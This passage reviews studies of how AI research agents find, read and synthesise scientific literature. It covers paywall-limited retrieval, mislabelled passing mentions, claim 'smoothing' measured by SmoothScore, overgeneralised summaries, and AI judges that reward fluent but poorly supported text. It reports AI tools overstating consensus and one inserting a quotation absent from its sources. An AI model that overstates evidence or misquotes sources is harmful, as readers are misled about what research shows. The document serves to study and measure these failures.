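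Some articles were hard for the tools to retrieve even though they were free to read. The American Meteorological Society opens its articles to everyone after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests. Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles without the login, while Codex, which the site did not block, found eight. Wiley offers the text of *Weather* articles from before about 2005 only as scanned images, so a text search cannot match phrases in them. The five tools found two of the 11 *Weather* articles from that period, compared with seven of the 11 from other journals.

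Logging in gave the agents subscription access and also let them into some sites that had blocked them, so the test cannot separate the two effects. Each agent ran only once per condition, so chance could account for a few articles either way, but probably not for gains of 40 and 64.

Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that access, not capability, limited the search. The differences between companies mostly fit this conclusion. Without the controlled login, OpenAI's two tools found 42 and 40 articles, while Anthropic's found 15 and 7. Either the models differed in skill or websites treated the two companies' tools differently. With the same login, Codex and Claude Code differed by only three articles, which favours the explanation that websites treated the tools differently. Access does not explain everything, because even with the login Claude Code found far fewer of the older articles than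 Codex did, and both agents missed about a fifth of the set.

Writing scholars Mya Poe and Dylan Dryer argue that AI-written reviews have a "missing middle" because the tools cannot reach many papers from the 1990s to the early 2020s. Their essay is summarized in Academica's *Gen AI’s production of “missing-middle” literature reviews harms research*. In the five-tool search, the tools together found 78% of the articles from 2020 onward but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. This supports the view that the tools find recent papers more readily than those from the middle period. The set had only four articles from before 1995, too few to show whether older classics also fare better than the middle.

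### When a paywall matters less

Paywalls may matter less when a title or abstract is enough to identify a relevant paper. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared three chatbots with 20 systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. The researchers used the ordinary chat mode with web search and asked each question 36 times, varying the chatbot and the user's stated role. On average, a response named 39.2% of the studies the Cochrane reviewers included. The average was 63.1% for GPT-5.5, 37.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

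Of the studies named in at least one response, 56% were open access, compared with 45% of those never named, a difference that was not statistically significant. After adjustment for the other predictors, only a study's size significantly predicted whether a chatbot would name it. Each doubling of the number of participants raised the odds of being named by 50%.

This result probably differs from the Spanish plume result because the tasks differ. A trial's abstract is free to read and usually names the treatment and the patients, but an article that mentions the Spanish plume once may do so only in its body text, behind the paywall.

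Liu and colleagues also measured how much repeated runs of the same prompt agreed. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of included studies named in both by the number named in either. The average was 0.80 for GPT-5.5 and 0.56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A ranking based on a single run per tool, as in the Spanish plume test, can therefore be unreliable.

Low recall also occurs outside meteorology and medicine. *TaxoBench* (2026) tested whether deep research agents could find papers that experts had cited, and the best agent found 20.92% of them. Three newer agents found at most 25.14%, mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

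### How publishers treat AI agents

Publishers have reasons to block bots. In *Love, Death & Robots* (Lloyd, 2026), the head of the access-management company LibLynx describes bots that overload journal websites by copying content in bulk. His company classified 50 million access requests to about 30 publishers and attributed 36% to bots. Only 14% of all requests came from bots it could verify as legitimate.

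Lloyd says that common security tools leave publishers with two poor choices. Strict settings block useful AI agents and even some researchers who connect through a university, while loose settings stop very little. Strict settings can therefore block an agent working for one researcher as well as a program that copies a whole site.

Access can also change without any change in the AI tool. *The User Has Changed. Has Scholarly Publishing?* (Lovegrove Hansen, 2026) reports that the JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, blocked all AI crawlers in early 2024 and began to readmit selected ones in autumn 2025. Lovegrove Hansen works for Silverchair, which runs publishing platforms, and encourages publishers to build direct connections for AI agents. In a webinar in May 2026, only 9% of the audience were evaluating or building them. If more publishers build these connections, the gap between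 the two conditions in the login test could shrink quickly.

Al Kalbani and colleagues advise researchers to search with subscription access, but some licences may forbid this. UC Irvine Libraries warns in its *Conditions of Use and Licensing Restrictions for Electronic Resources* that many vendors prohibit using their content with AI tools, and that users are responsible for knowing the limits. So a researcher with a valid login may be unable to reproduce the 82-article search without breaking a contract.

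### Exact quotations and poor judgement

Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM received PDFs of all 102 articles for the reading test. This is a form of oracle retrieval, so failed searches could not have caused their mistakes. Each tool filled in a table with one row per article, recording how the article used the term and giving a supporting quotation with its page number.

The quotations were mostly exact. All 100 of Codex's appeared word for word on the pages it named. All 101 of Claude Code's were also genuine, but three had the wrong page number. NotebookLM altered the wording of seven of its 101 quotations, and 52 of the other 94 were not on the page it gave.

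The tools were much worse at judging whether an article discussed the plume or merely mentioned it.

| | Codex | NotebookLM | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial articles labelled correctly, of 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Passing mentions labelled substantial, of 84 | 66 (79%) | 65 (77%) | 34 (40%) |
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Recall here is the share of the 18 substantial articles that a tool labelled substantial, and precision is the share of its "substantial" labels that were right. Codex gave that label to 84 articles:

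precision = 18 / (18 + 66) = 0.21

A tool that labelled every article substantial without opening any would also have a recall of 1.00, and its precision would be 18/102, or 0.18. Codex and NotebookLM did barely better. A review based on their labels would greatly exaggerate how deeply meteorologists have studied the Spanish plume. Better search would not correct this, and could make it worse by supplying more passing mentions for the tool to mislabel.

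The tools also recorded whether each article described a prefrontal trough, a band of low pressure ahead of a cold front. The human reviewers had marked seven articles as describing one. NotebookLM identified six of those seven but also reported a trough in 33 other articles. Codex identified only one of the seven and had no false positives.

Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, found a similar split in a different field. They gave seven models 18 papers on how strongly calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein. The models reported the binding values correctly at least 99% of the time, but were right only 80.7% of the time about which preparation of the protein the researchers had measured.

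Their work also gives a reason for caution about benchmarks, because the human-made reference data sometimes turned out to be wrong when almost all the models disagreed with it. Al Kalbani and colleagues counted every disagreement with the human table as a tool's error. Some of the disputed labels may be matters of opinion, but this is unlikely to explain most of Codex's 66 disagreements.

### Two experts rate the syntheses

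The same three tools then wrote a synthesis of the 102 articles, organized around ten themes. Two experts rated each theme from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written it. One was Schultz, who knew the literature from his own review. The other was Alexandra Anderson-Frey, a specialist in severe storms who had not worked on that review.

| Tool | Writing, Schultz | Veracity, Schultz | Insight, Schultz | Writing, Anderson-Frey | Veracity, Anderson-Frey | Insight, Anderson-Frey |
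|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Both experts rated every synthesis higher for veracity than for insight. Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that the syntheses were largely accurate but offered little insight. This fits Anderson-Frey's ratings better than those of Schultz, whose insight scores were all above the midpoint of the scale. Schultz rated Claude Code only 0.1 points lower for insight than for veracity. He was harsher in his written comments, where he compared the tools to undergraduates who do not answer the question.

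The experts gave the same score in only 24% of cases, compared with the 20% expected if both had chosen at random among five scores. Schultz's scores averaged 0.94 points higher than Anderson-Frey's. Schultz ranked Claude Code's synthesis first overall, while Anderson-Frey preferred Codex's.

Each expert's ranking of the tools for writing also matched their ranking for veracity, although Schultz's order was the reverse of Anderson-Frey's. With three tools and some gaps of only 0.1 points, the match could be chance. It could also mean that an expert who likes the prose tends to trust the content, or the other way round.

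The prompt may have made the tools' output less insightful. It required a source and page for every claim, banned outside knowledge and prohibited presenting repeated assertions as facts. Nothing in it encouraged well-argued interpretation. The tools had to label each statement as a finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles, but the prompt did not define these labels, and both experts found them unclear. Al Kalbani and colleagues accept that the low insight scores may reflect these rules as much as the tools. They tried no other wording, so the size of any effect is unknown.

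### Errors that survived full access

All three tools overstated how far meteorologists agree. When asked for areas of agreement, NotebookLM claimed "absolute consensus" and presented the plume as the main cause of Europe's worst summer storms, although the prompt had forbidden claims of consensus that the sources did not demonstrate. *Europe's Elevated Mixed Layer*, a 2025 conference abstract by Schultz, Kirshbaum and Young, describes the picture in the same 102 articles as "unevidenced, inconsistent, unclear, and inaccurate". The articles disagree, for example, about whether the air comes from Spain, North Africa or both.

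NotebookLM's synthesis contained only two direct quotations, and both had errors. It attributed the first to a 2024 article on windstorms in France and cited a page number that the article does not have. The quoted sentence is not in the article, but it appears word for word in a referee's comment on the manuscript. It may have come from the model's training data, although the tools were supposed to work only from the supplied PDFs. The second quotation had the wrong page number.

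Another mistake came from the literature. One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer, as several of the 102 articles do, but the original 1968 definition says the plume is the warm, dry air above the moist layer. The sentence would have passed a citation check because real sources support it. Correcting it takes someone who knows which article defined the term and that later authors misused it.

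Some errors were simple scientific mistakes. One synthesis described a warm conveyor belt, a stream of rising warm air, as bringing in cooler air. Two renamed or invented technical terms, such as "undercutting" for "underrunning". None of the three reflected the fact that Spain lies on the path of air from Africa, which is central to the dispute over the plume's origin.

The tools did better when asked what researchers should study next. NotebookLM only repeated gaps authors had named, but Codex and Claude Code inferred new ones from what the articles did not cover. Both proposed settling the definition and tracing the air's origin across many events, as the human review had recommended. Claude Code also pointed out that some articles use the name for the dry air aloft and others for the moist air beneath.

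That is a useful insight, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket claim that the tools had none. But four of the ten themes in the prompt already reflected concerns from the human review, so the tools had some guidance. The models may also have seen that review in training, since it came out more than a year before the test.

### Did search or synthesis lose more?

The 18 substantial articles allow a rough comparison of what was lost in searching and in writing. Without the controlled login, no search found more than 12 of them, so a review based on any one search would have lacked at least six. When the tools had every PDF, Codex's synthesis cited 13 of the 18, NotebookLM's cited 16 and Claude Code's cited all 18. By this count, the searches missed more articles than the syntheses left out, which supports the view that retrieval comes first.

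Citing an article is a weak test, however. Claude Code reached all 18 by citing 79 of the 102 articles, and citing so much of the set takes little selection of what matters. The false consensus and the wrong definition also appeared in syntheses produced with the whole literature available, so more complete retrieval could not have prevented either error.

The study also did not have any tool write a review from its own search results. A direct test would have one tool write three reviews, using the 42 articles it found without a login, the 82 it found with a login, and all 102. Experts would then rate the reviews blind. This would show how much the missing articles change a review's conclusions and whether expert readers notice their absence.

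## Do AI-written syntheses claim more than their sources show?

A claim is overstated when it has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. Checking citations one at a time can miss this, because each paper may support part of a claim even though the combined findings are mixed. The false consensus in the Spanish plume syntheses was one example.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this failure smoothing. In one of their examples, the question was which of two designs looks more promising for AI models that handle both text and images. One design turns an image into discrete tokens, which the model predicts one after another, as it does words. The other, diffusion, produces an image by gradually removing noise. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with web search, answered that for a single general-purpose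 model, image tokens appear more promising than a design centred on Stable Diffusion, a well-known diffusion model.

Luna's main evidence included Emu3, a token-based model that beat the diffusion model SDXL in a human evaluation. But a table in the same paper shows that Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on GenEval, an automatic test of image generation. Other papers that Luna cited found that diffusion or hybrid designs scaled better and used computing power more efficiently. The Emu3 citation would pass a support check, yet someone who read all the cited papers would not find a clear winner. The word "appear" doesn't fix the claim, because the sentence still presents one approach as better.

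Smoothing can also hide untested assumptions and known failures. One report listed three techniques for making large models cheaper to run and concluded that using them together would keep even huge models fast. Each technique had cut costs in some setting, but no source had tested the combination. Gemini Deep Research wrote that if a car combines satellite positioning with motion sensors and laser maps, a forged signal "fundamentally cannot alter the physical reality of the road ahead". Its sources showed that the combination makes a car harder to fool, but they also documented failures.

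The wording of the question also matters. Singha Roy and colleagues saw more smoothing when the agent was asked which of two approaches was better, because it tended to drop qualifications to justify its choice. Requests for an overview of a topic had a similar effect.

### How SmoothScore works

Singha Roy and colleagues built a program called SmoothScore to measure how far a report overstates its evidence. It runs on language models throughout.

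1. It extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and keeps any hedges and conditions attached to them.
2. For each conclusion, one agent searches every document the report cites for supporting evidence. A second agent searches the same documents for evidence that limits or contradicts the conclusion.
3. It groups the evidence by aspect, so that findings on the same point sit together. In the image example, Emu3's win over SDXL and its lower GenEval score both fall under performance.
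4. A judge, GPT-5, scores the conclusion from 1 to 5 according to the smallest change that would make it faithful to the evidence.

| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change the scope, certainty or comparison, but keep the general direction |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

A score of 3 or more means material overstatement, and 4 or more means severe overstatement. Luna's conclusion about image tokens scored 4.

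The judge is told to weigh the evidence instead of counting quotations. For example, one report predicted that reinforcement learning would become "a mainstream component" of training for reasoning models. The agents found 61 pieces of evidence for this claim and 77 against it, but the claim scored only 2. Most of the objections showed that the method doesn't work everywhere, but the report had not claimed that it does.

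SmoothScore compares a conclusion only with the documents a report cites. A report that cited only favourable papers could therefore get a perfect score while contradicting most of the literature.

### Agreement with human judgment

Two of the researchers scored 73 claims themselves, without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5 gave the same score as the first researcher 56% of the time and was within one point 93% of the time.

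GPT-5 and the first researcher agreed less on which claims were materially overstated. The researcher gave a score of 3 or higher to 62% of the claims that GPT-5 scored that high. GPT-5 also exaggerated the differences between systems, putting Gemini Deep Research's average 1.33 points above Luna's, while the researcher put it 0.75 points above. Both ranked the three systems in the sample in the same order, so the rankings seem more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

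A separate test checked whether the evidence SmoothScore collects is useful. Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 revised their reports, and GPT-5 graded the revisions against lists of what experts thought a good answer should contain. Luna's score rose by 0.4 points when it revised without new material and by 4.4 when it used the collected evidence, while Sonnet 5's rose by 1.1 and 12.0. These gains from the evidence were at least as large as those from the full documents. The evidence therefore contains material that experts look for, although this test doesn't show that the program balances it fairly.

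### Results for seven systems

The researchers scored reports from seven systems on 125 questions from four benchmarks. The largest benchmark, ResearcherBench, has 65 questions about AI research.

| System | Materially overstated | Severely overstated | Documents per report | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% | 9.9 | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% | 8.6 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% | 18.8 | 1% |
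| QUEST | 55% | 12% | 9.8 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% | 21.6 | 2% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% | 17.4 | under 1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% | 39.2 | not measurable |

QUEST and DR Tulu are open research agents, and the OpenAI and Claude models used their developers' web search tools. On every benchmark, at least 22% of each system's main conclusions were materially overstated. The share for Gemini Deep Research ranged from 85% to 93%. The share of conclusions that were severely overstated ranged from about 1% for Sol on one benchmark to 35% for Gemini Deep Research on two.

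Overstatement is common, even after allowing for a judge stricter than a human reader. But the difference of a few points between Sonnet 5 and DR Tulu means little.

Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more (a rank correlation of 0.37, just short of statistical significance), with Gemini Deep Research at the extreme. Longer source lists give the second agent more text to search for qualifications, which could inflate the overstatement scores of systems that cite heavily. If that were the main cause, a system's scores should also rise in the reports where it cites more, but within systems the correlation was only 0.03.

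### Finding a source and reading it

A search tool usually returns a page's address with a short extract, so an agent can cite the page without opening it. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none of the pages it cited. It worked mostly from extracts with a median length of 585 characters, roughly a short paragraph. An extract of that length can include a paper's main result but omit the conditions under which it holds.

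The figures for the Claude models are less certain. Anthropic's search tool returns encrypted page content, so the researchers could count only the pages the models fetched in full. Sonnet 5 may have seen much more text than the 2% figure suggests.

QUEST opened 74% of the pages it cited, but it received only extracts from them. A separate model read each page and chose an extract to fit what QUEST was looking for, which could easily leave out a finding that complicates the answer.

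Reading only the abstract carries a similar risk. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used an open OpenAI model to rate how strongly different sections of about 14,000 articles stated their main result. The claim was weaker in the discussion section than in the abstract in six of the eight journals, all except the humanities and social science journals. All eight journals came from one publisher, and Thelwall did not test whether summaries based on abstracts were more confident.

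To test the effect of reading, Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents cited in their original reports, turned off web search and had them write new reports. In some runs they also told the models to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements and avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion.

| Set-up | Materially overstated, Luna | Materially overstated, Sonnet 5 |
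|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Either change alone helped somewhat, and the two together more than halved the rate for both models. The instructions describe much of what the judge penalizes, so it isn't surprising that they improved the score. But they helped far more when the models had the full documents, presumably because a model can't report a condition that isn't in the text it was given.

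In one web-search report, for instance, Luna wrote that the training method in one paper "appears stronger" than the method in another. When given the full documents, it reported the higher scores but added that the two studies had tested their methods differently, so the scores did not show which method was better.

The full-document runs overstated less than the original reports, but they used only documents that those reports had already cited, so better searching cannot explain the difference. A system can find the right paper and still overstate its findings because it has read only a fragment.

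### The same studies, different conclusions

Full access to the evidence does not ensure a cautious conclusion either. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews, as full text where it was freely available and otherwise as abstracts. The models answered 284 questions about whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no difference, with the option of answering that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. The researchers kept only questions that the supplied text could answer.

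The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the Cochrane reviewers 62% of the time. The models did worst when the reviewers had judged an effect uncertain, often choosing a more definite answer. Telling the models to consider each study's design and quality did not solve the problem.

DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study pointed to the reviewers' answer, but only 41% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues take the drop as a sign that models rely too readily on weak studies. But part of the drop comes from how agreement was measured. A study counted as agreeing if DeepSeek V3 reached the reviewers' answer from that study alone, so questions with full agreement were ones it could already answer correctly from any one of the studies.

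### Broader claims in summaries of single papers

Overstatement can begin with a single paper. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a result:

- a finding about particular people becomes a statement about a whole category;
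- a past-tense result moves into the present tense;
- a description becomes a recommendation.

In one trial, weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. Among the newer models, the number of summaries with one ranged from 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 89 for LLaMA 3.3. Asking for accuracy usually increased the number. When Peters and Chin-Yee told DeepSeek not to introduce inaccuracies, its count rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24.

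Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader statements were justified, and some may have been. All the models they tested are now old, but Belem, Wu and colleagues (*From 'May' to 'Is'*, 2026) found a similar tendency in newer models, most of them small versions. When five models summarized and rewrote 500 abstracts, they made claims sound more certain 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they made them sound less certain. A language model made these comparisons, and the researchers had checked its judgments against those of human readers only for single sentences.

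The two studies found different effects from setting a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend this setting because it greatly reduced broad conclusions. In Belem and colleagues' tests on single sentences, it increased changes in certainty. The studies measured different problems, so a user can't assume that one setting will fix both.

### Do human writers overstate less?

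Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with those that experts wrote for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

Journalists are a less demanding comparison. Belem and colleagues found that 23.9% of human-written news sentences changed the certainty of the scientific finding they reported. When models rewrote the same findings as news, 44% to 75% of their sentences changed it. The journalists may have had other information and different aims, so the comparison was not controlled.

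Models may also assess research less sceptically than experts do. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models gave scientific conclusions higher ratings than either laypeople or experts did. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) examined abstracts of cancer studies for spin, which makes a trial's results sound better than they are. Models could detect spin when asked to, but it influenced them more than it did clinicians and researchers, and they repeated it in plain-language summaries.

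The gap between human and AI summaries is not always large. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists' summaries scored only slightly higher overall than those by three models, and a Claude Sonnet model scored close to the specialists. This need not conflict with Peters and Chin-Yee's odds ratio of 4.85, which covers only GPT-4 models and DeepSeek. In their test on abstracts, Claude's summaries were not significantly broader than the originals.

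## Can readers and AI judges tell supported text from fluent text?

Readers who do not open the sources can judge an answer only by how it reads, how well cited it looks and what they already know. In early 2023, Liu and colleagues studied four generative search engines, which answer queries in prose with citations. They compared the first impression the answers gave with the pages cited. They gave each engine 1,450 queries, including past Google searches, new questions from Reddit, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford.

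The 34 paid annotators first rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that an answer was fluent and cohesive, and that it was helpful and informative. They compared its sentences with the cited pages in later steps, so the ratings reflect their impressions before checking.

| Search engine | Fluency | Perceived usefulness | Claim coverage | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
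| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 4.48 | 4.50 | 51.5% | 74.5% |

YouChat had the highest ratings for both fluency and usefulness, although only one in nine of its sentences had full support. Differences in support between types of question also barely showed in the fluency ratings. For Google searches that a Wikipedia passage could answer, 58.5% of sentences had full support, compared with 47.8% for the essay, debate, Reddit and how-to queries. Average fluency was 4.50 for the first group and 4.47 for the second.

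People tended to rate engines with higher citation precision as less useful, with a correlation of −0.96. The four engine averages in the table give the same value, so the correlation appears to rest on just four data points. It covers only one month and doesn't show that, within one engine, the answers people found more useful had worse citations. Claim coverage had no similarly clear relationship with usefulness. Perplexity.ai had the highest coverage and the second-highest usefulness rating.

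Liu and colleagues suspect that close copying explains the pattern. Copied text nearly always agrees with its source, which raises precision, but it may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. An annotator had good reason to mark this answer down because it didn't address the question, even though its citations were accurate.

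Bing Chat stayed closest to its sources, scoring 44.1 on a 0-to-100 measure of shared wording, while the other three systems scored between 22.3 and 30.0. But YouChat copied more closely than perplexity.ai and still had lower precision, so copying explains Bing Chat's position better than it explains the order of the rest. If the hypothesis is right, the correlation arises because some of the well-supported text was irrelevant, not because unsupported text attracts readers.

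### What voters reward

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on a public website between March and May 2025. Users asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed models with web search, and voted for the answer they preferred.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same format for questions about scientific literature. Its initial voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. Both models wrote from the same retrieved papers, so differences between their answers came from writing and citing, not from search.

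Both teams used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates how strong each model is from its wins and losses. Adding a feature of the answers, such as length, shows whether it goes with winning after allowing for the strength of the models:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + β × (feature in A − feature in B)

A positive β means that answers with more of the feature tended to win. The teams found these values of β:

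| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |

In Search Arena, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. One step up on the normalized scale multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.34 for supporting citations and 1.31 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

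These two coefficients come from only about 800 conversations, in which a language model compared each claim with the cited page, so the analysis could have missed a modest preference for supporting citations. Longer answers also tend to contain more citations of every kind, so both coefficients may partly reflect users' preference for longer answers. Still, the votes were not random, since expert annotators agreed with users on 68% of a sample of 100 comparisons, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

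Many of the irrelevant citations were also hard to spot. Miroyan and colleagues describe sources only loosely related to the claim, and claims that differed subtly from the cited page. A user would usually have had to open the page to notice.

The SciArena researchers voted quite differently. Supporting citations helped an answer, irrelevant or contradicting ones hurt it about as much, and the total number of citations hardly mattered. This is the best evidence here that some readers favour supported text, but it does not show how they recognized it. They may have opened the cited papers or already known them, or other faults in the sentences with bad citations may have put them off.

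### More variety, fewer citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, keeping comparisons with a clear winner and at least one citation in each answer. They measured how varied the citations were with the Shannon index:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer with eight citations spread evenly over four papers has a diversity of 2. If five of the eight go to one paper and the other three papers get one each, diversity falls to about 1.55.

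Researchers preferred answers with fewer but more varied citations. An increase of one standard deviation in an answer's citation diversity relative to the competing answer raised its chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.5). The same increase in its relative number of citations lowered that chance by 3.5 points (1.8 to 5.3). Both effects are small, and the first is barely distinguishable from zero.

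The second result seems to contradict the small positive coefficient for citation count in the original SciArena analysis, probably because Hou and colleagues held diversity, length and content constant. Answers with more citations usually cite more papers, but when diversity stays the same, the extra citations are mostly repeats. Researchers may therefore dislike repeated citations without disliking long reference lists.

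A second dataset gave a similar result. In *ResearchQA*, Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) had 31 PhD-level annotators compare answers from two models, and 169 of these comparisons were suitable for the reanalysis. Diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points, and citation count lowered it by 6.5. Mismatches between in-text citations and the reference list, which a reader can notice without opening any sources, lowered it by 10.1 points.

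Search Arena and SciArena differ in their questions and sources as well as their users, so comparing them does not establish that citations mislead the public but not researchers. Search Arena users asked for anything from recommendations to sports news, and the models cited web pages. SciArena's models cited only scholarly papers.

The studies also measured different things. Hou and colleagues recorded the number, variety and age of citations, which don't show whether a source supports the claim it's cited for, so their findings can't confirm or refute Search Arena's finding about irrelevant citations. Only the original SciArena analysis is directly comparable to that finding.

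Annotators in both SciArena and ResearchQA had access to the cited sources, but none of these analyses shows that anyone opened them. A preference for varied citations could come from careful checking or from a quick look at the reference list.

### When experts have to check

An overall preference can hide what an expert would notice if asked. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) first had five experts rank reports from three systems at a time by whatever standard they liked. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes, whereas scientists in the OpenScholar test spent five minutes on a comparison.

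Two experts gave the same verdict on only 55.0% of pairs. Much of the disagreement involved ties, and agreement rises to 82.9% if pairs where only one expert declared a tie get half credit. The experts' preferences matched the verdict implied by an AI judge's citation scores about 42% of the time. Some experts gave more weight to coverage or relevance, and others to citations.

Hwang and colleagues then asked the experts to rate relevance and coverage, pick five to eight central claims in each report, and compare those claims with the evidence. This took about 90 minutes per set of three reports. In a follow-up, the experts and the AI judge assessed the same claims and agreed 69% of the time on claim coverage and 75% on citation precision. The AI judge was usually more lenient.

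The AI judge agreed less often with experts who knew the topic deeply. Their ratings of claim coverage matched on 63.3% of 60 pairs when experts chose existing questions in or near their field, and on 53.3% of 75 pairs when experts wrote questions on topics they knew intimately. Hwang and colleagues think deeper knowledge made the experts expect more thorough support. The samples were small, but the result suggests caution about using AI judges in place of specialists.

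### AI judges without the sources

According to Shi and colleagues, most evaluations of long AI-written reports use a language model to score general qualities such as factuality, coherence and readability. These judges predict experts' preferences only moderately well. In SciArena, the best judge, OpenAI's o3, chose the answer that researchers preferred 65.1% of the time, while a second expert agreed with the first 82% of the time. In ResearchQA, two people agreed 84% of the time, and an AI judge agreed with them 71% of the time. Giving the judge a list of points that a good answer should cover raised its agreement to 74%. The judges were models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

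Hou and colleagues had four open models judge the SciArena and ResearchQA comparisons without access to the cited documents. In SciArena, all four favoured varied citations by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points, a stronger preference than that of the researchers who judged the same comparisons. Three of the models also clearly favoured longer answers, while the researchers showed no significant preference for length. In ResearchQA, however, people preferred longer answers more strongly than any AI judge did.

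To test whether these judges react to damaged references, the researchers also altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left its text unchanged. Wrong years or scrambled titles lowered the preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the links, so that titles led to the wrong web addresses, lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges.

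Swapped links would be a more serious fault than scrambled titles for a reader who wants to verify a claim. Readers can spot a scrambled title immediately and still reach the right paper through its link, but they would notice swapped links only by following them, which these judges could not do. The judges also penalized incorrect past years more than impossible future ones, so they were apparently not just checking whether the dates were plausible.

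### Fluent reports with faulty reasoning

Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *DREAM* whether automatic scoring detects bad arguments in fluent text. They chose ten questions that require careful reasoning, such as how a 10% price cut would affect an online shop's sales next month. For each, an AI agent wrote a sound report and a flawed one from the same source material. The flawed reports read just as smoothly but contained circular arguments, unsupported causal claims, false equivalences or cherry-picked evidence.

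The researchers scored both versions in two ways:

- RACE, the scoring method of a widely used benchmark called DeepResearch Bench, has a language model write criteria for each question and then grade the report against them.
- DREAM's own reasoning score uses an agent that prepares difficult questions about the report's argument. It extracts the relevant reasoning, looks for outside evidence and deducts points for gaps, unsupported inferences and ignored counter-evidence.

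The flawed reports scored about 9% lower than the sound ones under RACE and about 40% lower under DREAM's reasoning score. Under RACE, several flawed reports scored higher than their sound counterparts.

The comparison favours DREAM in two ways. Its rubric deducts points for the kinds of flaw the researchers inserted, while RACE also grades presentation and coverage, which they tried to preserve. RACE scores would therefore be expected to drop less, but this doesn't by itself explain why some flawed reports scored higher than their sound counterparts. With only ten pairs, chance differences between the reports could have contributed. No human readers rated these reports, so the test doesn't show whether people would have noticed the flaws.

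Ben Avraham and colleagues found a similar weakness with outdated information. They produced three reports on each of 20 fast-changing topics, one with information up to December 2025 and two with earlier cut-off dates. RACE's average score for comprehensiveness was 50.0 for both the current reports and those that stopped at January 2025. On a question about the current pope and his policies, the outdated report scored 53.8 and the current one 48.3, although a new pope had taken office in May 2025. The outdated report scored zero on a checklist that an agent built from current web sources.

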